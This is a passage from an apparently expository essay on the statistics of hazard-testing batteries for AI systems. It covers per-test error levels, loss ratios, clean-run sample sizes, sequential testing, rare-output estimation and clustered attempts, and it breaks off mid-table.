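| One, with a 10% prior | 10% | 0.6% | 162 |
| Ten, with a 10% prior each | 65% | 6.0% | 15.8 |
| A hundred, with a 10% prior each | over 99.9% | 46% | 1.2 |

With ten domains, the 5% level is too lenient for a loss ratio of 100. The evaluator needs (1 + o)¹⁰ − 1 to be at most 0.01, so o can be at most about 0.001. Since o is the prior odds of 1/9 multiplied by the per-test level and divided by 0.90, the level has to be about 0.8%. With a hundred domains, it falls to about 0.08%. For large loss ratios the general formula is approximately

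per-test level ≈ (chance of clearing a safe domain) / (m × L × O₀).

The number of domains appears in the denominator, so this looks like the Bonferroni correction, which the intersection-union theorem made unnecessary.

### Why the theorem still holds

The theorem limits the chance that a hazardous system passes the battery, whereas the 6% is the chance that a system that passes is hazardous. In the ten-domain example, only about 1.2% of hazardous systems pass, well under the theorem's 5% limit. But hazardous systems are common before testing and only 35% of safe systems pass, so hazardous systems make up 6% of all those that pass.

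The gap is much larger with a hundred domains. A hazardous system has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, yet almost half of the systems that pass are hazardous. This is because only about one system in 38,000 lacks all hundred hazards, and even those systems have only about a one-in-38,000 chance of passing. Reducing false alarms barely lowers the share of passing systems that are hazardous. If each test cleared a safe domain 99.9% of the time, most safe systems would pass, but that share would still be about 43%.

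Testing all hundred domains is still better than testing fewer, despite the 46%, because a clean test reduces the chance of a hazard in its domain from 10% to 0.6%. If the evaluator tested only ten domains, the chance of a hazard somewhere among the hundred would remain above 99.9%, even if all ten tests were clean. An all-clear claim about those ten would be more likely to be true, but only because it covers fewer domains.

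### Whether added tests add new hazards

A longer battery may only divide the same hazards more finely. If the evaluator splits each of the ten domains into ten narrower ones, for example by replacing "cyber" with separate tests for finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and so on, the chance that the system has some hazard is still 65%, but each of the hundred tests now has a prior of about 1%. After a clean battery at the 5% level, the chance of at least one hazard is 5.7%, almost the same as with ten tests. A loss ratio of 100 requires a level of about 0.85%, so the evaluator has no reason to tighten the tests just because splitting the domains has produced more of them.

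Much of the dispute over correcting for multiple tests in a hazard battery is therefore about whether added tests cover new hazards. If they do, a battery that finds no hazard supports a stronger claim, and its tests must be stricter for that claim to be equally believable. The per-test error level can stay the same if the added tests only divide up the same hazards.

Independence between hazards is a stronger assumption than it may look. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* (Greenland and Hofman, 2019) quotes the statisticians Berry and Hochberg, who argue that the quantities in realistic problems usually depend on one another, so results for one should change beliefs about the others. An AI system's general ability could link hazards in this way.

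Suppose a quarter of systems are advanced and have each of the ten hazards with a probability of 40%, while the rest have none. The prior for each domain is still 10%, but a clean battery at the 5% level now leaves only about a 0.09% chance of any hazard. Nine clean results are good evidence that the system isn't advanced, which makes a hazard in the tenth domain unlikely. But if the less advanced systems have even a 1% chance of an isolated hazard in each domain, perhaps because of specialised training data, the chance of any hazard rises to about 0.65%, mostly because of those isolated hazards. An evaluator should have evidence for such a link between domains before relying on it. Without that evidence, independence is the more cautious assumption when the priors for each domain are fixed.

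### Stricter levels for costlier domains

A missed bioweapons capability could do far more damage than a missed capability to write convincing spam, so testing both at the same error level seems wasteful. If the losses from different hazards add up, the expected loss after a clean battery is the sum of each domain's loss ratio times its remaining probability of hazard. When these probabilities are small, the evaluator should deploy if the sum is at most 1.

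One natural way to divide this allowance is to give each domain an equal share of the expected loss. With m domains, the level for domain i is then

level for domain i ≈ (chance of clearing a safe domain) / (m × Lᵢ × Oᵢ),

where Lᵢ and Oᵢ are its loss ratio and prior odds. The next table keeps the 10% priors and the 90% chance of clearing a safe domain, but divides the ten domains into three groups.

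| Domains | Loss ratio for each | Level for each test |
|---|---|---|
| One, such as biological weapons | 1,000 | 0.08% |
| Four | 100 | 0.8% |
| Five | 10 | 8% |

A single level for all ten domains would have to be about 0.56% to keep the expected loss the same. If clearing a domain takes an unbroken run of failed attempts, the length of the run grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the level. If all domains also have the same threshold rate, giving each an equal share of the expected loss minimises the total number of attempts, which is about a quarter lower than with a single level. If attempts in one domain are unusually expensive, as laboratory attempts may be, giving that domain a larger share of the expected loss and being stricter elsewhere reduces the total cost.

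The error level depends on both severity and likelihood, because the formula multiplies the loss ratio by the prior odds. A hazard that is ten times worse but has a tenth of the prior odds gets the same level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, reach a compatible conclusion with a different model, in which testers build up a set of tests as systems become more dangerous. They advise dividing investment between tests for the most severe dangers and tests near the current estimated frontier, where a new system is more likely to cross a danger threshold.

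Setting different error levels for different domains makes the battery's overall error rate less informative. The theorem's limit on false certification is now 8%, the level for the least harmful domains, although a system with the bioweapons capability has at most a 0.08% chance of passing. A regulator could also cap every level at 5%, but this would require more testing in domains where a missed hazard does less harm.

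The total loss isn't always the sum of the losses from each missed hazard. If the first missed hazard already causes an irreversible disaster, a second may add little to the loss. This hardly matters in the ten-domain example, because the chance of two or more hazards remaining after a clean battery is under 0.2%.

### The loss ratio behind a conventional level

An evaluator who keeps the usual 5% threshold is implicitly judging the costs of errors. Kaivanto and Steel describe how to work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it, given the base rate and the accuracy of the test.

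The earlier uplift study has 80% power at the 5% level, and its null hypothesis is that the hazard is absent. If the uplift of concern has a 10% prior probability of being present and is otherwise completely absent, the significance level that minimises expected loss depends heavily on the loss ratio.

| Loss ratio | Best significance level (chance of a false alarm) | Chance of a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
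| 1 | 1.7% | 36% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 39% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.09% |

The usual 5% level is the best choice when the loss ratio (how bad a missed hazard is relative to a false alarm) is about 3.3. After a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, the ratio is about 0.33, so the evaluator is treating a false alarm as three times as bad as a missed hazard. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 implies a ratio of only about 0.09 if the researchers tested each comparison at the 0.1% level, although they had warned about false negatives. They probably never intended that trade-off. Kaivanto and Steel note that people also choose thresholds out of convenience or inertia, so one cannot infer anyone's motives from an implied loss ratio.

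Greenland and Hofman make the same criticism of the Bonferroni correction in epidemiology. They think it suits only special applications in which everyone with a stake agrees that real effects are very rare and that false positives are so much worse than false negatives that a few per cent power for each hypothesis is acceptable. Hazard tests with a hazard-absent null are in almost the opposite situation. Under the hazard-present null, a stricter level guards against missed hazards, so a high loss ratio can justify it.

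Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose calculating the best significance level for each study. The researcher states the smallest effect that would matter and how serious a false positive and a missed effect would each be, then finds the level that gives the lowest weighted average of the two error rates. Mudge and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of tadpole numbers in eight lakes that had never held fish and three lakes from which fish had been removed. The lakes with fish removed had about a third as many tadpoles, but the p-value was 0.14, so the original study found no significant difference. At the 5% level, the study had a 49% chance of missing even a large effect. They calculated that a 19% level would cut this chance to 21% and make the difference significant.

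In another of their examples, a comparison of crop yields on three soils has a p-value of 0.025. They calculate a best significance level of 0.7% if a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative, 1.4% if the two are equally serious, and 2.8% if a false positive is a quarter as serious. The difference is significant only at the 2.8% level.

They treat the two errors as equally serious unless there is strong justification not to. That seems reasonable for basic research but wrong for releasing an AI system, where the test exists because missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. They also ask whether resource companies should be encouraged to run weak environmental studies that could detect only extreme damage. The same concern applies to a developer testing its own system.

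### Whether evaluators should weigh the costs

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but only report how probable the evidence makes them. Evaluators could then leave these judgements to a regulator, which would apply its own loss ratio. Rudner had anticipated this objection, and replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough.

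Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical reply, using the example of animal studies of dioxins. A toxicologist who demands stronger evidence before attributing cancers to dioxins will report fewer false effects but miss more real ones. Scientists also risk error when they choose a method and classify the data, long before they report a conclusion. Decision-makers never see many of these choices, so they can't correct them. *Inductive Risk* similarly argues that scientists have to manage the risk of mistaken conclusions and need more than purely scientific values to do so.

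Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth keeping where possible, and reporting upper bounds helps with that. But someone has to fix the number of attempts in advance. If the evaluator stops after 300, even a perfectly clean result has a p-value of 4.9%, which is too high for a regulator with a loss ratio of 100 who needs a level of 0.8%.

### When nobody agrees on the numbers

This approach requires a prior probability of a hazard, which nobody knows, and a cost for a catastrophe, on which nobody can agree. A developer may sincerely believe that the chance of a bioweapons capability is 0.1%, while a critic puts it at 30%. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) raises this problem for climate science. The cost of wrongly concluding that the planet is warming is too hard to calculate and varies between decisions, so the paper describes limiting false positives as more reasonable than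 estimating their cost.

That argument suits a general scientific finding, which thousands of people may use for different purposes, better than the release of one system. A release is a particular decision with identifiable consequences, and it implies a loss ratio even if no one states it, as the calculation for the uplift study shows. Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, accepts that people with different stakes will disagree, because the right adjustment is extremely sensitive to costs. He still concludes that decisions cannot be justified without stating those costs.

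An evaluator can report results for a range of assumptions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) does this for an algorithm that decides whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence. The paper fixes seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and reports the average cost of the algorithm's decisions at each. The next table gives the per-test level that each combination of prior and loss ratio requires for the ten-domain battery.

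| Prior for each domain | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 8.9% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.81% | 0.08% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 0.21% | 0.02% |

The 5% level is strict enough in only three of the nine cases. The levels differ by a factor of about 4,000, but the amount of testing needed varies much less. At a threshold of 1%, each tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds only about 230 clean attempts per domain, so it may take less work to satisfy the more worried party than to settle the argument. Even a loss ratio of one million requires only about 1,400 clean attempts per domain, although at that point the chance that the test itself was faulty would be a larger concern than bad luck. Someone who considers the loss infinite has in effect decided against release before testing starts, because no finite number of attempts would be enough.

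Ranges alone do not produce a decision, and a developer could choose the most convenient cell of the table. A regulator can prevent this by publishing one fixed error level for each class of hazard. The level will be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone can criticise it before any particular system is being assessed, and competitors face the same standard. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, suggests a more flexible version, in which researchers test one hypothesis at several levels and attach a different decision to each. For example, clearance at 5% might permit a trial with a few trusted partners, while general release would require clearance at 0.8%. Aisbett finds that such tests can keep expected costs acceptable without researchers having to search for a single best level.

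A worst-case rule avoids priors by choosing the level that performs best under the least favourable circumstances. One version, minimax regret, minimises the largest expected loss from making the wrong choice. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) cites Tetenov's calculation that this rule justifies a 5% level only if the decision-maker gives Type I errors 102 times as much weight as Type II errors, and a 1% level only if the weight is 970 times as much. With a hazard-present null, a Type I error is a missed hazard, so a weight of about 100 is quite plausible. The figures don't transfer directly to the ten-domain battery, because they come from a model of a single decision in which a slightly harmful product causes only a slight loss.

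Viviano and colleagues base a different worst-case rule for drug approval on the applicant's incentives. The regulator sets the level so that a company with only ineffective drugs could not expect to profit from testing them. If a trial costs $5 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the level should be 0.5%, because at 5% testing an ineffective drug would bring in an average of $50 million. When each drug can win its own approval, the right correction depends on how the cost of testing rises with the number of drugs. If testing ten drugs costs no more than testing one, the company gets nine extra chances for free, and the regulator should apply the full Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of drugs, no correction is needed. Using cost data from real trials, they find that a 5% level for one test should fall to 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, but never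 below 1.4%.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) adds that a regulator gains nothing by setting the error level below the point at which applicants with bad products stop applying. The best level is at or above that point, and may be close to it when false approvals are far worse than false rejections.

For AI systems, the rule would require very strict error levels, since automated tests are cheap compared with the revenue from a successful release. The rule works as a deterrent only if developers know whether their system is hazardous. A developer who believes a hazardous system is safe will apply for certification however strict the level is, and the regulator then depends on the test to find the hazard.

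## Deciding how many trials each test needs

After fixing the error level, the evaluator must calculate how many trials each test needs. This is simple arithmetic for one domain but harder for ten, because a safe system that usually passes one test will rarely pass all ten.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

The one-sided test clears a domain if so few successes would have a probability of at most α, the error level, for a system exactly at the threshold rate p₀. For k successes in n independent attempts, the binomial distribution gives that probability:

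P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts succeed. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual normal approximation works badly when only a handful of successes are expected.

With no successes, only the first term is left. The domain clears if (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α, which means

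n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

For a 1% threshold and a 5% significance level, this gives 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 clean attempts. A Bonferroni correction for ten domains lowers the level to 0.5% for each domain, which raises the number to 528.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate after n attempts with no successes. The 95% bound is the value of p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For small p, this is close to 2.996/n, which the rule of three rounds to 3/n. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that 520 clean prompts give a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The 3 becomes 4.6 for a 99% bound and 5.3 for a 99.5% bound.

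Software often reports a two-sided interval, which requires more trials. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a success rate. This interval allows half of the 5% error at each end, so its upper limit after n clean attempts is about 3.7/n. Getting that limit below 1% takes 368 clean attempts, compared with 299 for a one-sided limit. Either convention is defensible, but readers can't check the claim unless they know which one the evaluator used.

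### Why safe systems fail a battery of clean runs

Suppose a system succeeds on 0.1% of attempts in every domain, a tenth of the threshold rate, so it satisfies the all-clear claim. It gets through 299 attempts without a success with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, so it usually passes any one test. But it passes all ten only 5% of the time. With 528 attempts per domain, it would pass all ten 0.5% of the time.

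Adding attempts makes this worse if the rule allows no successes, because each extra attempt is another chance for an isolated success. The evaluator can instead make more attempts and allow a few successes. Each row of the table gives the smallest number of attempts for which a system with a true success rate at the 1% threshold has at most a 5% chance of being cleared. The last two columns assume that the tests are independent and that the true success rate is 0.1% on every test.

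| Successes allowed | Attempts per domain | Passes one test | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 42% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 77% |
| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 92% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 98% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 299 to 773, a factor of 2.6, makes an all-clear about 18 times as likely while keeping the same 5% limit on false certification.

Three successes in 773 attempts at a hazardous proxy task are decent evidence that a system's success rate is below the 1% threshold, because a system at that threshold would average almost eight. A reviewer may still hesitate to clear the system. If even three successes seem intolerable for some task, the 1% threshold is probably too high for it, and the evaluator should openly lower the threshold instead of insisting on no successes.

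The 92% depends on how far below the threshold the system is. At a true rate of 0.3%, a system passes one 773-attempt test 80% of the time, but it passes all ten only 10% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all ten to about 86% takes roughly 1,700 attempts per domain, with up to ten successes allowed in each. The evaluator therefore also needs to choose a rate below the threshold at which a system should reliably pass. A small pilot run can suggest this rate, provided that the evaluator doesn't count the pilot's attempts in the test. If the system never succeeds, 299 attempts per domain are enough, and it passes every time.

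### Dividing the Type II error

Companies that test product changes have faced the same problem. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change after trying it on some users. A change might aim to increase the minutes of music people play, but Spotify also checks "guardrail" metrics, such as minutes of podcasts, which must not fall by more than a set margin. Each guardrail gets a non-inferiority test, and Spotify releases the change only if all of these tests succeed, just as every test in the hazard battery must succeed.

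Schultzberg and colleagues prove two lemmas that are mirror images of each other. For M tests:

- If one significant result is enough for the decision, divide the Type I error by M and leave the Type II error alone.
- If every test has to be significant, leave the Type I error alone and divide the Type II error by M.

The first half of the second lemma is Berger's result. The other half adds up the tests' false-alarm probabilities, using the same reasoning as the Bonferroni correction. If each of ten tests wrongly withholds clearance at most 1% of the time, the whole battery does so at most 10% of the time.

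When each test's null hypothesis is that the hazard is present, a Type II error is a false alarm. The evaluator therefore chooses how often a safe system should pass the whole battery, then calculates the false alarm rate each test can have. A target of 90% leaves 10% for false alarms, or 1% for each of the ten tests. The first design in the table that meets this limit uses 773 attempts and allows three successes, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. A safe system then passes the whole battery at least about 92% of the time, even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the tests' false alarm rates.

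Evaluators who plan each test separately are likely to miss that the chance of passing every test falls as tests are added. Power of 80% is conventional for one test, but Schultzberg and colleagues note that ten independent guardrail tests with 80% power all pass less than 11% of the time. They found no discussion of correcting for this in the literature on online experiments, although statisticians knew of it.

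Low statistical power can lead researchers to relax their criteria for success. *Multiplicity Problems in Clinical Trials* (Huque and Röhmel, 2010) describes arthritis drug trials with four main endpoints: tender joints, swollen joints, and overall ratings by the doctor and the patient. Some of the treatment effects were small, so the trials lacked the power to show an effect on all four. Researchers began to require only three significant results, plus a fourth that at least trended in the right direction. Later trials combined the measurements into a single outcome, which was whether each patient had responded.

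That softer rule made some sense for arthritis, because all four endpoints largely reflect the condition of the same joints. Accepting nine clearances out of ten would be a serious mistake for a hazard battery, because a system that could do the biology task every time and nothing else would pass despite being dangerous. Running more attempts at each task restores the power while still requiring all ten clearances.

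Checks on the testing itself also use up part of the allowance for false alarms. Spotify will not release a change if a quality check fails, for instance if the two groups of users differ in size by more than chance would explain. Suppose an evaluator throws out a battery when too many runs crash, and such checks wrongly stop 5% of sound batteries. A 90% target then leaves 5% for the ten hazard tests, or 0.5% each. The 773-attempt test no longer qualifies, and the evaluator needs one with 913 attempts and four successes allowed. If the checks alone wrongly stopped more than 10% of sound batteries, no number of attempts could reach the target.

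### Stopping early

A fixed plan of 773 attempts is wasteful when the first few hundred are enough to decide whether the system passes. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt and stop once there is enough evidence. It compares two success rates, here the 1% threshold and the 0.1% rate at which a system should pass.

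1. Start with a ratio of 1. The ratio is the probability of the results so far for a system at 0.1%, divided by their probability for a system at 1%.
2. After a failed attempt, multiply the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After a success, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
3. If the ratio reaches 20, stop and clear the domain.
4. If it falls to 0.01, stop and withhold clearance.
5. Otherwise, make another attempt.

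The 20 is 1 divided by the 5% error level. Any series of results that ends in clearance is at least 20 times as probable for a system at 0.1% as for one at 1%. All such series together can have a probability of at most 1 for the first system, so they have at most 1/20 for the second. The same reasoning with the 0.01 limits the false alarm rate for a system at 0.1% to 1%. (Wald's own limits are slightly different and hold the error rates only approximately.)

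If no attempt succeeds, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 attempts and the system is cleared. Each success cuts the ratio to a tenth of its value, and it takes about 254 further failures to restore it. A system with one success is therefore cleared after 587 attempts, and a system with two after 842. If three attempts succeed within the first 257, the test ends without clearing the system.

A system at 0.1% needs about 440 attempts on average, 43% fewer than the fixed 773, and passes all ten domains about 96% of the time. This fits Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's claim that their sequential procedure uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, with the same guarantees.

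How many attempts a sequential test saves depends on the fixed test it replaces. No sequential rule can clear a domain at the 5% level after fewer than 299 clean attempts, because a system at the threshold has a slightly more than 5% chance of producing 298 in a row. For a system that never succeeds, the sequential test takes 332 attempts, compared with 299 for the simplest fixed test. It is slowest for systems whose true success rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of about 0.4%, it takes around 800 attempts on average, and a single run can take many more. The evaluator can cap the number of attempts and withhold clearance from any system still undecided at the cap. This preserves the 5% limit because a cap can only reduce the chance of clearance.

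Sequential testing differs from extending a fixed test that has gone badly. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and extends the run to 473 because the table allows one success in 473 attempts. The evaluator then extends it to 628 after a second success and to 773 after a third. Each stage looks valid on its own, but a system at the 1% threshold has about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four stages, more than double the stated error level. An evaluator who reports "three successes in 773 attempts" in a safety case should say when they chose 773.

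### Rare hazards

A 1% threshold is too high for many tasks that a user can easily repeat. The number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the threshold, as the next table shows. The middle column matches Kaur's figures for keeping false certification below 5%. The last column assumes ten domains and allows up to three successes in each. A safe system that succeeds at a tenth of the threshold rate would then pass all ten about 92% of the time.

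| Threshold rate | Clean attempts for one domain | Attempts for a ten-domain battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 7,730 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 77,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 775,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 7.75 million |

Kaur argues that for rare enough harms, no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety. The argument compares a hazardous rate with a safe rate that is a fraction r of it, and asks when a clean result can be strong enough. If τ is the required likelihood ratio (which the loss ratio and the prior odds determine) and N is the largest feasible number of independent attempts, the lowest hazardous rate that a clean run can address is approximately

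−ln τ / (N × (1 − r)).

Kaur sets N at 100,000 and r at one half. With these values, a clean result can't halve the odds of hazard if the rate is below about 0.0014%. The limit is about 0.005% for a tenfold reduction in the odds and 0.009% for a hundredfold one. For a category below the limit, Kaur advises requiring other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The paper doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological hazard is in this range, because nobody has measured the rates well.

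The ceiling of 100,000 trials is Kaur's assumption, and how reasonable it is depends on the task. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries from each of five small language models, for a total of more than 15 million. Collecting well over 100,000 short answers is evidently feasible, although thousands of answers to one query are not thousands of independent tests of a domain. If each attempt requires an agent to work for hours on a simulated network, even 10,000 attempts may be impractical.

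Kaur also checks eight published test suites against these numbers. They range in size from XSTest, with 250 prompts, to a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough for a rate of 0.1%. A system with a 0.1% harm rate would give a clean result 59% of the time on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, and 12% of the time on the SafetyBench subset.

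The suites do worse at comparing systems. Detecting with 80% power that a new model has a harm rate of 0.5% instead of the old model's 1% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. The eight suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect this difference. A developer could thus have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% but hardly any evidence that the model is safer than its predecessor.

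Kaur's abstract describes current benchmarks as "several orders of magnitude short" for rare, catastrophic harms, which seems too strong for the largest suite. By the 5% standard, that suite is about 14 times too small at a harm rate of 0.01% and about 143 times too small at 0.001%. AdvBench is about 58 and 576 times too small at the same rates. Only the smallest suite, or a stricter standard, gives a thousandfold shortfall. The largest suite is also a poor substitute for a hazard test, because it consists of multiple-choice questions and its makers removed the items with the most sensitive keywords. XSTest's 250 prompts are all safe and measure whether a model refuses too much.

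The paper is a single-author preprint that assumes its harm rates rather than measuring them on the suites or on any model. Anyone can recompute the required sample sizes from the binomial formula without relying on those assumptions, but the power figures apply only to a model whose harm rate is 1%.

More hopefully, Kaur finds that better attacks can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a week-long campaign by a skilled team would draw out the harmful behaviour from 90% of hazardous systems and trigger a false finding on 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing then lowers the odds that the system is hazardous by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. These figures are illustrative. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the team sends, because each prompt builds on the last.

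Here, too, requiring every domain to pass means that an acceptable system will often fail. If a domain passes only when two campaigns in a row fail to find the hazardous capability, the test would miss a hazardous system only 1% of the time, well within the 5% level. An acceptable system would pass one domain 81% of the time, but it would pass all ten only 12% of the time.

### When domains can share test items

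Evaluators can also reduce the number of trials by using the same attempts for several domains. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out when this helps. They treat each domain as a probability distribution over test items, and ask how many items an evaluator needs to estimate a system's average score in all m domains at once, each to within error ε.

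Sharing results across domains is useless if the domains have nothing in common, because results in one carry no information about the others. Wu and colleagues construct m such domains for which every method needs a number of samples proportional to m/ε², however it chooses its items. Aiming only to find the worst domain doesn't reduce this number, because the evaluator can't know in advance which domain is worst.

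If the domains overlap, the evaluator can draw items from one common pool and reweight the results for each domain. An item that comes up twice as often in the pool as in the chemistry distribution counts half as much towards the chemistry score. The estimates stay correct on average, but large weights make them noisy. Wu and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity V, the χ²-radius, which is small if one pool can cover every domain without large weights. The number of samples needed is then at most proportional to

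(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the allowed chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. They also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for a broad class of methods, and that the number has to grow with the logarithm of m even when the domains overlap heavily.

In the running example, suppose each of the ten domains draws some of its items from a common stock, such as tasks in reading technical documents, and the rest from its own stock. With the best choice of pool, the factor 1 + V is as follows.

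| Share of items from the common stock | 1 + V |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Half | 4.3 |
| 90% | 1.5 |
| All | 1 |

A cyber test and a chemistry test probably share few items, so an evaluator can't expect to gain much by combining them. A test for finding software vulnerabilities and a test for exploiting them may share many. An item counts as shared only if both domains would include it. It isn't enough that the same general ability helps with both.

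These bounds indicate how much sharing can save, but they are not suitable for setting the battery's sample sizes. They cover scores of any size, including those near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. For estimating a rate to within half a percentage point, 1/ε² is 40,000 before the other factors, whereas the one-sided test can clear a 1% threshold with 299 attempts. Reweighting also makes the exact binomial test invalid, because a success may count as 0.4 or 3 instead of 1.

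An evaluator can reuse attempts across domains without weighting them and still use the exact test, as long as each domain's sample is a random draw from that domain. If half of each domain's items are common to all ten domains, testing each domain with 773 attempts requires about 4,300 attempts in total instead of 7,730. The shared items make the tests' errors dependent, but the 5% limit on false certification holds without independence. Wu and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for claims about every possible input, which are stronger than bounds on an average rate.

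### Outputs that sampling never shows

Several papers from 2026 try to measure rare outputs without millions of attempts. Angell and colleagues show that testing one answer per query can miss harmful outputs. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of the 313 queries, a judge model rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. After 10,000 random answers per query, 74% of the queries had produced at least one harmful answer.

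To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they reweight samples as in the common pool. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal activations a vector that pushes it towards harmful answers, and sample from that version. A harmful answer that is a thousand times more likely from the unsafe version than from the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a rate of about 0.01% from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

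An evaluator can't put these figures into the one-sided test, because they are estimates without an upper bound. If the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the sample may contain none of that kind, and the estimate will be too low without any visible sign. The method also needs the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. It may suit refusals better than capabilities, because steering can make a model more willing to answer, but it is less clear that steering can make it more likely to succeed at a task it usually gets wrong.

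Each of their estimates also applies to only one wording of a query. For one query about belittling people, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about five in a trillion. An ordinary paraphrase raised it to 0.15%. An evaluator who bounds the rate for a single prompt therefore learns little about the domain, and has to sample prompts as well as answers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate even smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They study a much simpler event than a hazardous task, in which a small model with one, two or four layers picks a particular token as its most likely output. Their method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might become six steps, each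 with a one in ten chance given the step before. Multiplying the six estimates gives the probability of the rare event.

Existing methods that search for suitable inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. Some standard ways of scoring these estimates break down at zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose one that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own estimation method often does best when the two errors count about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate can beat it when underestimates count for much more. An evaluator worried about missed hazards would normally prefer to weight underestimates much more heavily. However, a method that overestimates on average can underestimate in a particular case.

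Nazeri and colleagues criticise estimates of this kind for having no guarantee, and instead compute a guaranteed lower bound. A language model builds its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. Since it never counts an answer twice, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses many harmful answers.

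Researchers asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from zero to about 10%. A tree search with the same budget proved that the probability was at least one in a million. The model can therefore give a harmful answer to this prompt, but the result doesn't show whether the rate is below 1%. A lower bound above 1% would rule out clearance, whereas one in a million is compatible with both a safe rate and a hazardous one. The evaluator still needs more attempts without a harmful answer to bring down the 10% upper bound.

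## Where the stated error rates fail

More attempts lower the upper bound only if each one adds information and the procedure can detect the capability. The 5% level also assumes that the evaluator ran the planned test once and reported the result, whatever it was. If any of these conditions fails, the formulas still produce a number, but the real chance of a false certification can be several times the stated rate.

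### Attempts that come in clusters

Few evaluators write 299 separate proxy tasks, because it is easier to write a dozen templates and generate 25 variants of each by changing names, file formats or wording. A system that fails one variant will often fail the others for the same reason, so the later failures add little evidence that it lacks the capability.

The correlation between attempts in the same cluster, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always give the same result. With m attempts in each cluster, the variance of the number of successes grows by a factor called the design effect:

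design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Each attempt in a cluster of m is correlated with the m − 1 others, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same cluster. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In an example from Kaur, clusters of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 299 attempts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. A system with a success rate at the 1% threshold has no successes in 88 independent attempts 41% of the time.

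Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only a rough guide, because it corrects the variance but not the probability of a run with no successes. A beta-binomial model is better. It gives each template its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the average. The next table compares several assumptions for a system that succeeds 1% of the time on average and is tested on 12 templates with 25 variants each.

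| Assumption about the templates | Chance of a clean run |
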